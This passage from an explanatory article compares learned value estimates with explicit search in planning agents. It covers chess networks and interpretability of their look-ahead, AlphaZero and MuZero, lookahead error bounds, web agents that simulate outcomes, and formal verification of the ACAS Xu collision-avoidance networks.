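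More accurate win probabilities wouldn't solve this, because when every move preserves a forced win, the true action gap is zero. An agent that chooses among those moves at random may never deliver checkmate. The earlier result that greedy choice is optimal with exact values assumed a discount factor below 1, which makes faster wins worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, checkmate in three would be worth 0.970 and checkmate in five 0.951. The network's estimates would then have to be accurate to within about 0.01 for the agent to be sure of choosing the faster win.

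Ruoss and colleagues used a different remedy, which makes their otherwise searchless agent rely on search in some positions. When the network gives each of its top five moves a chance of winning above 99%, and the search-based engine Stockfish confirms this, the agent plays whichever of those moves Stockfish ranks highest.

The agents also can't detect repetition from the network's input, which includes only the current position. This matters because a game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. In the terms of the first section, the network's state description isn't Markov. The researchers added a check that values a move at 50% if it would complete a third repetition. This keeps the agent from making a move that causes an avoidable draw, but it still can't anticipate a draw that an opponent can force several moves later.

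The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) argued in an essay that no amount of training could fix either problem, because both follow from the choice of input and output. The network sees only the current position, so it can't learn a rule about earlier ones, and it predicts only the chance of winning, which can be the same whether or not a move makes progress. With two rooks against a lone king, he noted, it could move the rooks aimlessly while every move still counted as winning, which no grandmaster would do. He also objected to the idea that the system had learned chess without search, since Stockfish's search produced the training labels and the remedy for won positions uses search during play. He was mainly criticizing readers who took the result as evidence that language models can learn meaning from text alone, and he acknowledged that the paper doesn't claim this.

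Ruoss and colleagues describe the two failures as minor technical issues and openly present their method as distilling a search program. They use "searchless" to mean that the agent performs no explicit search during play. Goldberg is right that the remedy for won positions doesn't fit that description. But his point about training is not an objection to amortized planning, which relies on a planner as the teacher. Blindness to repetition is avoidable, since Leela's networks receive the previous seven positions as well as the current one.

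### Better networks without search

More recent networks play better with less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer around the geometry of the chessboard, so it can easily relate squares along a diagonal or a knight's move apart. They trained it on games Leela had played against itself with search. Their 191-million-parameter network chose each move from a single evaluation and was rated 2374, versus 2299 for the largest ChessBench network on the same scale. It used 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the ChessBench network.

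But the new design also raised Leela's rating with search by more than 100 points, and versions that used it beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. A better network can strengthen play both with and without search, so the gap in strength between the two does not necessarily shrink.

A good estimate can beat a weaker one with search. In the *CHSM8* tests, ChessLFM gained about 310 rating points from search, which took 30 times as long per move. Two of the study's networks, using a single evaluation, scored 57.5% and 59.7% against ChessLFM with search. By contrast, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that rated 1,658 alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Its developers trained it for use with search, so its weakness without search doesn't show how well a network built for searchless play could do.

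### Future moves inside the network

A network without explicit search may still do some of the work of search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in a 15-layer Leela policy network. The network has separate internal numbers, called activations, for each square of the board, so researchers can test which squares affect a decision.

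Researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. The researchers altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that changed the network's preferred move. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. Replacing the activations for the third move's destination in one of the later layers cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. That square should have had no special importance if the network had ignored future moves. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the odds by a factor of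 only about 1.7 on average.

A second experiment tested a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The classifier alone would show only that the information is present, but the other experiments show that the network uses it.

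The researchers chose difficult puzzles and don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a Leela network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. The network must also fit any look-ahead into its fixed number of layers, while an explicit search can continue for as long as time allows.

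The network may find the right move internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same Leela network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but the last layers shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

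In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. One step of explicit lookahead to compare the two resulting positions would usually have corrected the mistake.

### Why imitating a search is the wrong target

Miłosz and colleagues argue that part of the problem is how developers train these networks. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often a search visits each move. A search visits some moves mainly to find out whether they are good, so the counts are an imperfect guide to which move to play without search.

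The value of a move also depends on how the agent will play afterwards. A sacrifice that wins only with exact follow-up moves may be the best choice for a program that can calculate them but a mistake for a network that will miss them. Q-learning and SARSA differed in the same way in the cliff example. Leela's training games also came from play with search, and a weaker player without search will reach different positions.

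The three researchers therefore took a released Leela network and continued its training by self-play without search. Let $v(s)$ be the network's estimate of the score that the player to move can expect, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. After a move $a$ the opponent is to move in position $s'$, so the first player's expected score is $1 - v(s')$. The training signal is the change in that player's expected score:

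$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

If the player expected 0.50 before the move and the opponent expects 0.35 after it, the move leaves the player with 0.65. The signal is $0.65 - 0.50 = 0.15$, and training makes the move more likely. Once a game ends, the true result replaces the estimate. Training also includes a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising. Without any such safeguard, self-play settled almost entirely on a single opening sequence.

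The experiment compared this method with a common alternative, a bonus for keeping the choice of moves varied, and with a network trained only on puzzle solutions. Each version received 2,000 training updates.

| Version | Puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.85% | – |
| Self-play with penalty for abandoning promising moves | 94.87% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with bonus for varied moves | 94.90% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
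| Training on puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The network trained on puzzles solved the most puzzles, including ones it had never seen, but lost 730 of its 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to training on a fixed set of positions that differ from those the network reaches in its own games. Every puzzle has a clearly best move that wins, so a network trained only on puzzles gets no practice in the quieter positions that make up much of a game. An agent that relies on a learned shortcut can therefore improve on a test of separate decisions while becoming much worse at the whole task.

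The gains from self-play were small. A variant of the method reached +16.6, but the researchers caution that this was the best of many settings they tried, so the figure is probably inflated. One of their examples also weakens the case that the imitation target is to blame. They cite puzzles in which Leela's last layers override the correct move, but Sandmann and colleagues found that a search would have put almost all its weight on that move, so the network failed to match a good target.

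Self-play also fixed only mistakes where the network had come close to choosing the correct move. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions. In 390 of these, it had given the correct move a probability below 5%, and self-play fixed none of them. Self-play fixed about 41% of the positions where the correct move had a probability above 30%. Like the delivery robot that never tried the bridge, a network can't learn from the results of moves it almost never plays.

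### What the method needs outside chess

Chess suits amortized planning unusually well. The rules are exact, the players can see the whole board, and a strong program can usefully evaluate any move in a fraction of a second. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs such a program as a teacher from the start and is unlikely to produce an agent much better than that teacher. Miłosz and colleagues expect their method to extend most naturally to other games and to planning problems where a search can supply a similar starting policy.

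A robot or a self-driving car usually has no equivalent of Stockfish. Its developers can run a planner in a simulator, but the network will then learn the simulator's errors along with the planner's answers. They can also train on records of human driving, which show what the driver did but not how the other options would have turned out. In ChessBench, training only on chosen moves produced a rating about 250 Elo points lower than training on values, even though the moves came from a program far stronger than any person.

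## The case for using the estimate inside a search

A developer can also have the agent search forward from its current situation and use the learned estimate only to guide the search and score the situations where it stops. People who favour this design trust the estimate as a guide to which options are worth exploring. They trust it less as a basis for the final choice, because the estimate may be wrong about an option's consequences and a search can check them.

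Dearden and Boutilier's *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (1994) describes an early version for a robot that fetches coffee. The robot searches to a fixed depth, carries out the best first action, observes what happened and searches again from there. Observing the outcome saves work because the robot can drop every branch that began with a different outcome. A known limit on the estimate's error saves more work. If the estimate is always within 1 of the truth and one action has already scored 7, the robot can stop searching an action with an estimated value of 4.

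In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas makes the strongest claim for search, arguing that the lookahead an agent performs while playing improves its performance more than the training beforehand. His main example is AlphaZero, whose trained policy he considers too inaccurate to play on its own.

### How AlphaZero searches

DeepMind's AlphaGo, trained partly on human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero then learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. All three use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and mostly explores promising moves.

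AlphaZero uses a single network to guide its search. For a position $s$, the network outputs the expected score $v(s)$ of the player to move and a probability $P(s,a)$ for each legal move $a$, called the policy prior. The program then runs hundreds of simulations, each adding one position to the search tree.

A simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At each position it selects the move with the highest value of

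$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, $\bar Q(s,a)$ is their average result and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. Suppose $c = 1$ and the network gives one move a prior of 0.8 and another 0.2. After 16 simulations, the first has 12 visits and an average result of 0.3, and the second has 4 visits and an average of 0.5. Their totals are 0.55 and 0.66, so the search turns to the move that the network thought less likely. If those averages held, that move would have about two-thirds of the visits after 100 simulations.

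When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position to the tree. The network estimates the position's value $v$ and supplies priors for its moves. (Older versions of the method usually played the game out from there instead, often with random moves.) The program then passes the value back up the path, switching between $v$ and $1-v$ as the turn changes, and updates the count and average of every move that led there.

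After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. A move with few visits may have a high average by luck, which is the winner's curse again. A move gets many visits only if its average stays good as the search examines more of the opponent's replies.

The search also produces training data. Let $\pi(a)$ be the share of visits that each move received and $z$ the final result of the game. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

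$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log P(s,a)$$

which moves the value towards the actual result and the prior towards the search's choices. The improved network guides a stronger search, whose games train the next network. No human player or existing chess engine has to act as the teacher.

Visit counts are an imperfect training target because they include exploratory visits, and this matters most when the search is small. In *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) used a task called Tightrope to show this. The task is a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each, most of which can end the attempt. With small searches, an agent modelled on AlphaZero had trouble learning which actions were safe. The researchers' own method, SAVE, trains on the values that the search finds, so when the search tries a bad action, SAVE learns that the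 action is bad. With large searches, both methods solved the task reliably. During a search, SAVE counts its learned estimate for each action as a single visit, so after nine simulations of that action, the estimate makes up only a tenth of the average.

### How much lookahead reduces the loss

The greedy-policy bound from the second section extends to deeper searches if the model is exact and the agent plans again at every step. If the estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, applying the Bellman equation to it once gives a new estimate that is wrong by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. This is because discounting multiplies the error in each next-state value by $\gamma$, and taking the maximum over actions can't increase it.

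Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, define an $H$-step lookahead policy as one that applies the Bellman equation $H-1$ times and then acts greedily on the result. The greedy choice now uses an estimate with an error of at most $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon$. Putting this in place of $\varepsilon$ in the greedy bound, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, gives

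$$L(s) \le \frac{2\gamma^{H}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1.98 for a one-step search, 1.81 for ten steps and 0.73 for a hundred. Searching ten steps instead of one lowers the bound by about 9%, and searching a hundred lowers it by about 63%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, searching ten steps lowers it by 61%, because the effective horizon is ten steps. A search has to cover much of the effective horizon before the guarantee improves substantially, and brute force can rarely search that far. Even with two actions per step and no chance events, there are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of a hundred actions.

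In a particular task, a short search may help far more than the bound suggests. The robot in the corridor stayed because its estimates made staying look 0.0001 better than leaving. If it looks two steps ahead, staying for both steps scores −0.029 and leaving at once scores −0.010, so it leaves. The bound falls only from 1.98 to 1.96, but the actual loss falls from 1.97 to zero. The second step helps because it adds another charge of 0.0197 to the comparison, enough to outweigh the errors.

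Bertsekas also points out that in a finite, discounted problem, a long enough search with an exact model finds the optimal action however bad the estimate is. The length required depends on the action gap. If the smallest gap is 0.02 and the estimate may be off by as much as 1, the search needs 459 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 to guarantee the right choice.

### When the model is wrong

Outside games, the agent usually has to learn its model too, and each step of a search can add to the model's error. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bounded the combined effect. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and value estimates between 0 and $V_{\max}$. If the planner finds the best plan according to its model, the loss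 is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Bigl[\,C + \gamma^H\varepsilon\,\Bigr], \qquad C = \varepsilon_m\Bigl(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\Bigr)$$

The factor $t$ appears because the model may go wrong at any step. After $t$ steps, the predicted probabilities can be off by up to $t\varepsilon_m$, so rewards far into the plan are the least certain. The last term covers the risk that the search applies its value estimate to a state that the agent won't reach.

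Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, so $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are both 1. The discount factor is 0.99, the value estimate is within 0.001 of the truth, and $\varepsilon_m$ is 1 in 100,000. The bound then has these two parts:

| Lookahead depth | Part from the value estimate | Part from the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.200 |
| 10 steps | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
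| 100 steps | 0.001 | 0.084 | 0.085 |

The intermediate depth has the best guarantee of the three. If the model were ten times less accurate, the total for a hundred steps would be 0.84, which is worse than the total for searching only the first step.

The part of the bound that comes from the value estimate shrinks much faster here than in the previous bound because the denominator is $1-\gamma^H$ instead of $1-\gamma$. To simplify the proof, Sikchi and colleagues assumed that the agent carries out all $H$ steps of each plan, so it relies on the value estimate only once every $H$ steps. An agent that replans at every step relies on the estimate every time, and may keep abandoning plans before it reaches their rewards. With an exact model, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and ten-step plans, the bound is 0.19 if the agent completes each plan and 1.81 if it replans at every step.

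It would still be unwise for an agent with an imperfect model to complete every plan, because it would ignore any sign that events had departed from the plan. LOOP, the method that Sikchi and colleagues tested, replans at every step, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover it. When LOOP can learn only from a fixed dataset, it also plans with several learned models and gives lower scores to plans when the models' predictions disagree.

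### Search as a Newton step

Bertsekas offers a different explanation for why even a short search can work well. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing its curve with the tangent at the current guess and solving that instead. The Bellman equation is curved because it takes a maximum over actions. Fixing the policy removes the maximum and makes the equation linear. For the greedy policy, this linear equation is the tangent at the current estimate, and its solution is the greedy policy's true value. An agent that looks one step ahead and acts on the result therefore obtains the value that one Newton step would produce.

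Newton's method converges very quickly near a solution. In the standard case, the error after each step is proportional to the square of the error before it. Rawat compares two ways of solving the Bellman equation. Repeatedly applying the equation takes about 458 passes to reduce the error by a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Policy iteration, in which every round is a Newton step, typically finishes in 5 to 10 rounds.

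Bertsekas explains the idea with a family of control problems simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a machine is $x$ units from its target. At each step it makes a correction $u$, which moves it to $x+u$ and costs $x^2+u^2$. The lowest possible total cost is $1.618x^2$, but the learned estimate is $3x^2$, which is 85% too high. Looking one step ahead, the agent minimises

$$x^2 + u^2 + 3(x+u)^2$$

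and chooses $u = -0.75x$, which leaves a quarter of the offset. If the true cost of this policy is $Kx^2$, then $K = 1 + 0.75^2 + 0.25^2K$, so $K = 1.667$. The policy costs only 3% more than the best one. With a second step of lookahead, the excess falls to 0.06%, because the search improves the estimate before the Newton step.

But Newton's method can fail if it starts too far from the solution. Suppose the machine's offset doubles at each step unless corrected, and the estimate is $0.5x^2$ when the true figure is $4.236x^2$. With one step of lookahead, the corrections are so weak that the offset still grows by a third at every step. Adding a second step of lookahead is enough to stabilize the machine. Bertsekas argues that longer lookahead generally widens the range of estimates from which the method succeeds.

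The argument depends on an accurate model and a search that finds the best action within it. If outcomes are random, the planner may replace later chance events with typical values to save computation, but it must account for the full range of outcomes at the first step. With a finite set of actions, the Bellman equation also has corners where the best action changes. Bertsekas relies on extensions of Newton's method that allow for corners, but performance can still change abruptly there. For example, if the corridor robot's two estimates had each been off by 0.0099 instead of 0.01, it would have left immediately and lost nothing.

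### Strength with and without search

The best-known evidence for search comes from AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind reported in 2017 that the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the first version of AlphaGo. Search therefore added 2,130 points. It also made Leela much stronger in the ChessBench tournament, adding 440 points, though the two gains aren't directly comparable because the games and rating pools differ.

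Better training can substitute for some of that search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. With each tenfold increase in training computation, an agent could play equally well with about 15 times less search, down to a single position per move.

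Whether search or longer training takes less computation depends on how often the agent will act. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of computation and search takes 15 per move. Training ten times longer takes another 9,000 units and saves 14 per move, so it uses less computation overall after about 640 moves. Search is more efficient for an agent that makes a few difficult decisions, because it works only on the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

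Jones's result weakens Bertsekas's claim that training is secondary, at least in Hex, where training and search could replace each other over a wide range. But the boards were small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, and the best trained agents matched it. The amount of search needed to replace a given amount of training may be different in a game where no network comes close to perfect play.

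### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero needs the exact rules of the game to search. Its successor MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model instead. One part of its network turns recent observations into a list of numbers that serves as the state. Another predicts the reward and the next state from that state and a proposed action. A third predicts a policy and a value, as in AlphaZero. MuZero learns to predict only the rewards, values and policies that its search needs, not future screen images. It achieved the best results of its time on Atari games and remained superhuman at chess, shogi and Go.

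*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks to find where its search was useful. The tasks included Atari games, simulated robot control, a box-pushing puzzle and Go on a 9×9 board. In the scores below, 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full program.

| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
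|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from search during training, which gave the network better targets and more useful experience. Searching to a depth of two during training was enough for reasonable results even in Go. Search during testing made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum.

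These results support using search to train the network more than using it to check each decision. In most of the tasks, the trained network could have acted without search and done nearly as well, as supporters of amortized planning would expect. But the agents were tested on the same tasks they had trained on, so their networks had already learned from searches of similar situations. The tasks were also mostly deterministic, and the agents could observe nearly everything that mattered.

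Planning with a learned model can also work when the value estimate is poor. Lin and colleagues use a version of the Sikchi bound to explain why the robot controller TD-MPC2 performs well in some tasks even though it overestimates values. The bound can be only part of the explanation, because TD-MPC2 plans just a few steps ahead, which barely reduces the effect of errors in the value estimate when the discount factor is close to 1. Some of the overestimate may also be the same for every plan TD-MPC2 compares, and that part would not affect which plan it chooses.

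### Agents that act on websites

A language-model agent that operates a website has no exact model of what each click will do, but it can use a language model to predict the result in words. Gu and colleagues tested this with an agent called WebDreamer in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). For each promising action, the language model describes what would probably happen next and scores how far that would advance the task. The agent then performs the highest-scoring action.

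WebDreamer simulates the outcomes of possible actions before choosing one. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on replicas of a shop, a forum and a classified-advertising site, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from about 18% to about 24%. An agent that searched by trying actions on the replica sites reached about 26%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these success rates are out of date, but the comparison suggests that simulated outcomes can provide much of the benefit of real ones.

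An agent that tries actions for real must also be able to return to its earlier state before trying the next option. Researchers can reset a replica website, but an agent that has submitted an order on a live site, sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file can't go back and explore a different branch. It has entered what the first section called a closed set of states. After it sends an email, for example, every state it can reach includes the sent email.

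Developers can sometimes avoid this by giving the agent a copy of the system to experiment on, such as a cloned database. But the copy won't include the person who receives the email, and that person's response may be what matters most. The agent then has to search using a learned model, which is likely to be weakest where mistakes are irreversible, since no developer can let an agent make thousands of mistaken payments to learn what happens. A delivery robot whose model comes from a thousand safe crossings of a bridge has the same problem, because its model never predicts a collapse, however many steps ahead it searches.

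## The case for shortcuts only within verified limits

Planning by search can repeat a learned estimate's mistakes if the search uses a model learned from the same limited experience. Some engineers therefore argue that, when a mistake could kill someone, the estimate should replace planning only in situations where someone has proved that its behaviour is acceptable. In all other situations, they want the agent to switch to a fallback, which may be a slower method, a simpler one or a person.

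Researchers have developed this idea most fully for aircraft collision avoidance. Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration leads development of its successor, ACAS X. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, still issues vertical instructions, while the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also order turns.

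### From a table to a network

ACAS X models an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. For turns, the state has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous instruction. Once a second the system issues one of five instructions, called advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which requires no manoeuvre. The rewards include a large penalty for a near-collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and small penalties for disturbing the pilot.

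A computer applies the Bellman equation to every state on a grid and stores the resulting action values in a table. In flight, ACAS Xu looks up the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the highest value. As with the ChessBench networks, all the planning happens in advance, but the table holds a computed answer for every grid point.

The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers used fewer grid points where values change smoothly, which left 120 million states and 600 million values, or just over 2 gigabytes. That was still too large for certified aircraft computers, where a table under about 120 megabytes would have been acceptable. Newer computers could hold the table, but certifying them is slow and expensive.

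Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the table with a neural network of about 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size. When trained on the ordinary squared error, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the action gaps in many states are so small that minor errors changed the order of the advisories. They then penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the value of the best advisory or raised the value of another. This increased agreement on turns to 90–94%, and over all states the network disagreed with the table about 2% of the time. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so they split it into 45 small networks, each for one previous advisory and one value of the time to lost vertical separation.

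The first set of small networks had about a quarter more near-collisions than the table in simulation. After two changes to the training data, the final set did about as well as the table in 10 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors:

| Share of encounters with | Table | Final networks |
|---|---|---|
| A near-collision | 0.0147% | 0.0145% |
| Any alert | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| A reversal of the turn direction | 2.7% | 3.1% |
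| An alert that stopped too early and resumed | 9.7% | 8.0% |

The two near-collision rates correspond to about 1,470 and 1,450 cases, too close to show that either system is safer. In some encounters the networks did better than the table they had learned from. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the networks varying smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one to the next.

### One advisory or a whole encounter

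A simulation can't test every possible encounter, but verification tools can cover a whole range of inputs at once. One of them, Reluplex, represents a network as a system of equations and searches the range for any input that breaks a stated rule. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds throughout the range. Researchers have used it to check the rule that the network must output a turn command if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

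A rule like this covers only one output, so it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. The turn may come too late, or the network may reverse it a few seconds later. Ruling that out requires a closed-loop analysis that follows both aircraft's motion and every later advisory until the encounter ends. Small mistakes can add up over such a sequence, as they did for the robot in the corridor.

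Earlier closed-loop analyses, including *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), covered the ACAS Xu networks only for limited sets of starting conditions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran aimed to cover all starting conditions.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran worked backward from near-collisions to look for ways the aircraft could have reached them. They divided all the near-collision states into small regions by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion, with 1,267,200 regions in their first attempt.

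Suppose the last advisory before one of these near-collisions was a weak left turn. The equations of motion then give exactly the set of states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. Bak and Tran check which of those states would have led the network to advise a weak left turn. They round each state to a point on a grid before passing it to the network, so they only have to run the network on a finite number of points. They discard the states where the network gives a different advisory, then repeat the procedure for the second before that.

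The search ends in one of two ways. If no predecessors are left, no encounter can lead to that near-collision. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, then an ordinary encounter can end in a near-collision, at least when the inputs are rounded. The researchers then replay that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If it still ends in a near-collision, they have a real counterexample. If it doesn't, they halve the grid spacing in one dimension and try again. They proved that continued refinement must eventually either show the rounded system to be safe or produce a real counterexample.

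The analysis made assumptions that favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Even so, the method usually found real counterexamples in less than a minute.

In one case, the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but their own aircraft was flying at only 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113, and the turn didn't take the slower aircraft far enough away. Another case was more troubling because the system caused the near-collision. A fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the slower aircraft was already clear of its path. The networks ordered a right turn and kept the aircraft turning until it was back in the intruder's path, about 250 feet away. A system can therefore reduce the total number of near-collisions,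 which is what simulations usually measure, and still cause some.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the speed of the aircraft that carried the system. They proved the rounded system safe between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, in about 32 minutes of computing, but found another real counterexample between 950 and 1,000. The networks' permitted range starts at 100 feet per second, so the proof covers less than a fifth of it.

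The proof also has two gaps. It applies to the system with rounded inputs, so an operator relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

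### Did compression cause the failures?

Bak and Tran didn't replay these encounters with the original table, so their results can't show whether it has the same faults. Other studies offer only indirect evidence.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the prototype networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of states where the advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states that needed a manoeuvre. This suggests that compression changed many decisions where they matter most. But the tables used in the comparison contain about 450 million states, compared with 120 million in the 2018 table, so the networks may have learned from an earlier version, which could explain some of the mismatch.

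There is also evidence that a table can be at fault. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined the table for airliners, which involves no neural network. They worked out the positions and speeds from which each advisory would provably prevent a near-collision, then compared these with the table's advisories. Parts of the table were provably safe, but elsewhere following it could lead to a near-collision. Their test was strict because it rejected an advisory even if ACAS X would have corrected it in time. It also covered only climbs and descents, so it doesn't show how the table for turns would have handled Bak and Tran's encounters.

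In the first encounter, the networks could not have reacted earlier to the fast intruder, and the table might have been too late as well. But the networks ordered a weak turn for most of the encounter, and a strong one might have been enough. In another encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction, but as numerical inputs to a network they are as far apart as possible. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A table whose grid treats the two ends as neighbours would not have this problem.

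So the cause is still unsettled and may differ from case to case. Replaying each encounter using the table the networks were trained on would show the cause directly.

### Why other networks passed

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved two similar systems safe. They built VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, simplified open-source versions of the airliner and unmanned systems, and trained networks on the tables.

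The method works forwards in time. It divides the states into small cells and uses a verification tool to list every advisory the network might give in each cell. It then assumes the aircraft could be anywhere in the cell and receive any of those advisories, and marks every cell the aircraft could reach a second later. It repeats this step until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If none of those cells includes a near-collision, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. Because the method overstates where the aircraft can go, a failed proof doesn't mean that a real near-collision is possible.

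HorizontalCAS passed, with a guaranteed separation of 1,046 feet, but its assumptions were much narrower than Bak and Tran's. The aircraft with the system always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. When Bak and Tran applied their own method to the ACAS Xu networks at those two speeds, the rounded system was also safe. The two studies' results are therefore consistent at those speeds, and most of the apparent conflict comes from the range of speeds each study assumed.

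Small changes to the assumptions broke the HorizontalCAS proof. Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5%. The original networks also failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. After the researchers reduced the penalty for alerts in the underlying decision process and retrained the networks, the proof held for turn-rate variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but the system alerted more often.

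VerticalCAS was more robust. It remained safe against an intruder in level flight even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared. But a three-second delay in the pilot's response made near-collisions possible. The system would order a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier order to climb, and would then reverse its advice. Adding a rule against a second reversal made the system provably safe again. A later study of vertical networks, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), proved some advisories safe but also found an unsafe reversal from a climb to a descent.

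### Safety nets

A developer who finds errors in a network can retrain it, but retraining may introduce new ones. Alternatively, the developer can keep the network and store the correct answer for each state where the network is wrong, a combination called a safety net. Before each decision, the system checks whether the current state is on the list of exceptions. If it is, the system uses the stored answer from the original table. Otherwise, it uses the network.

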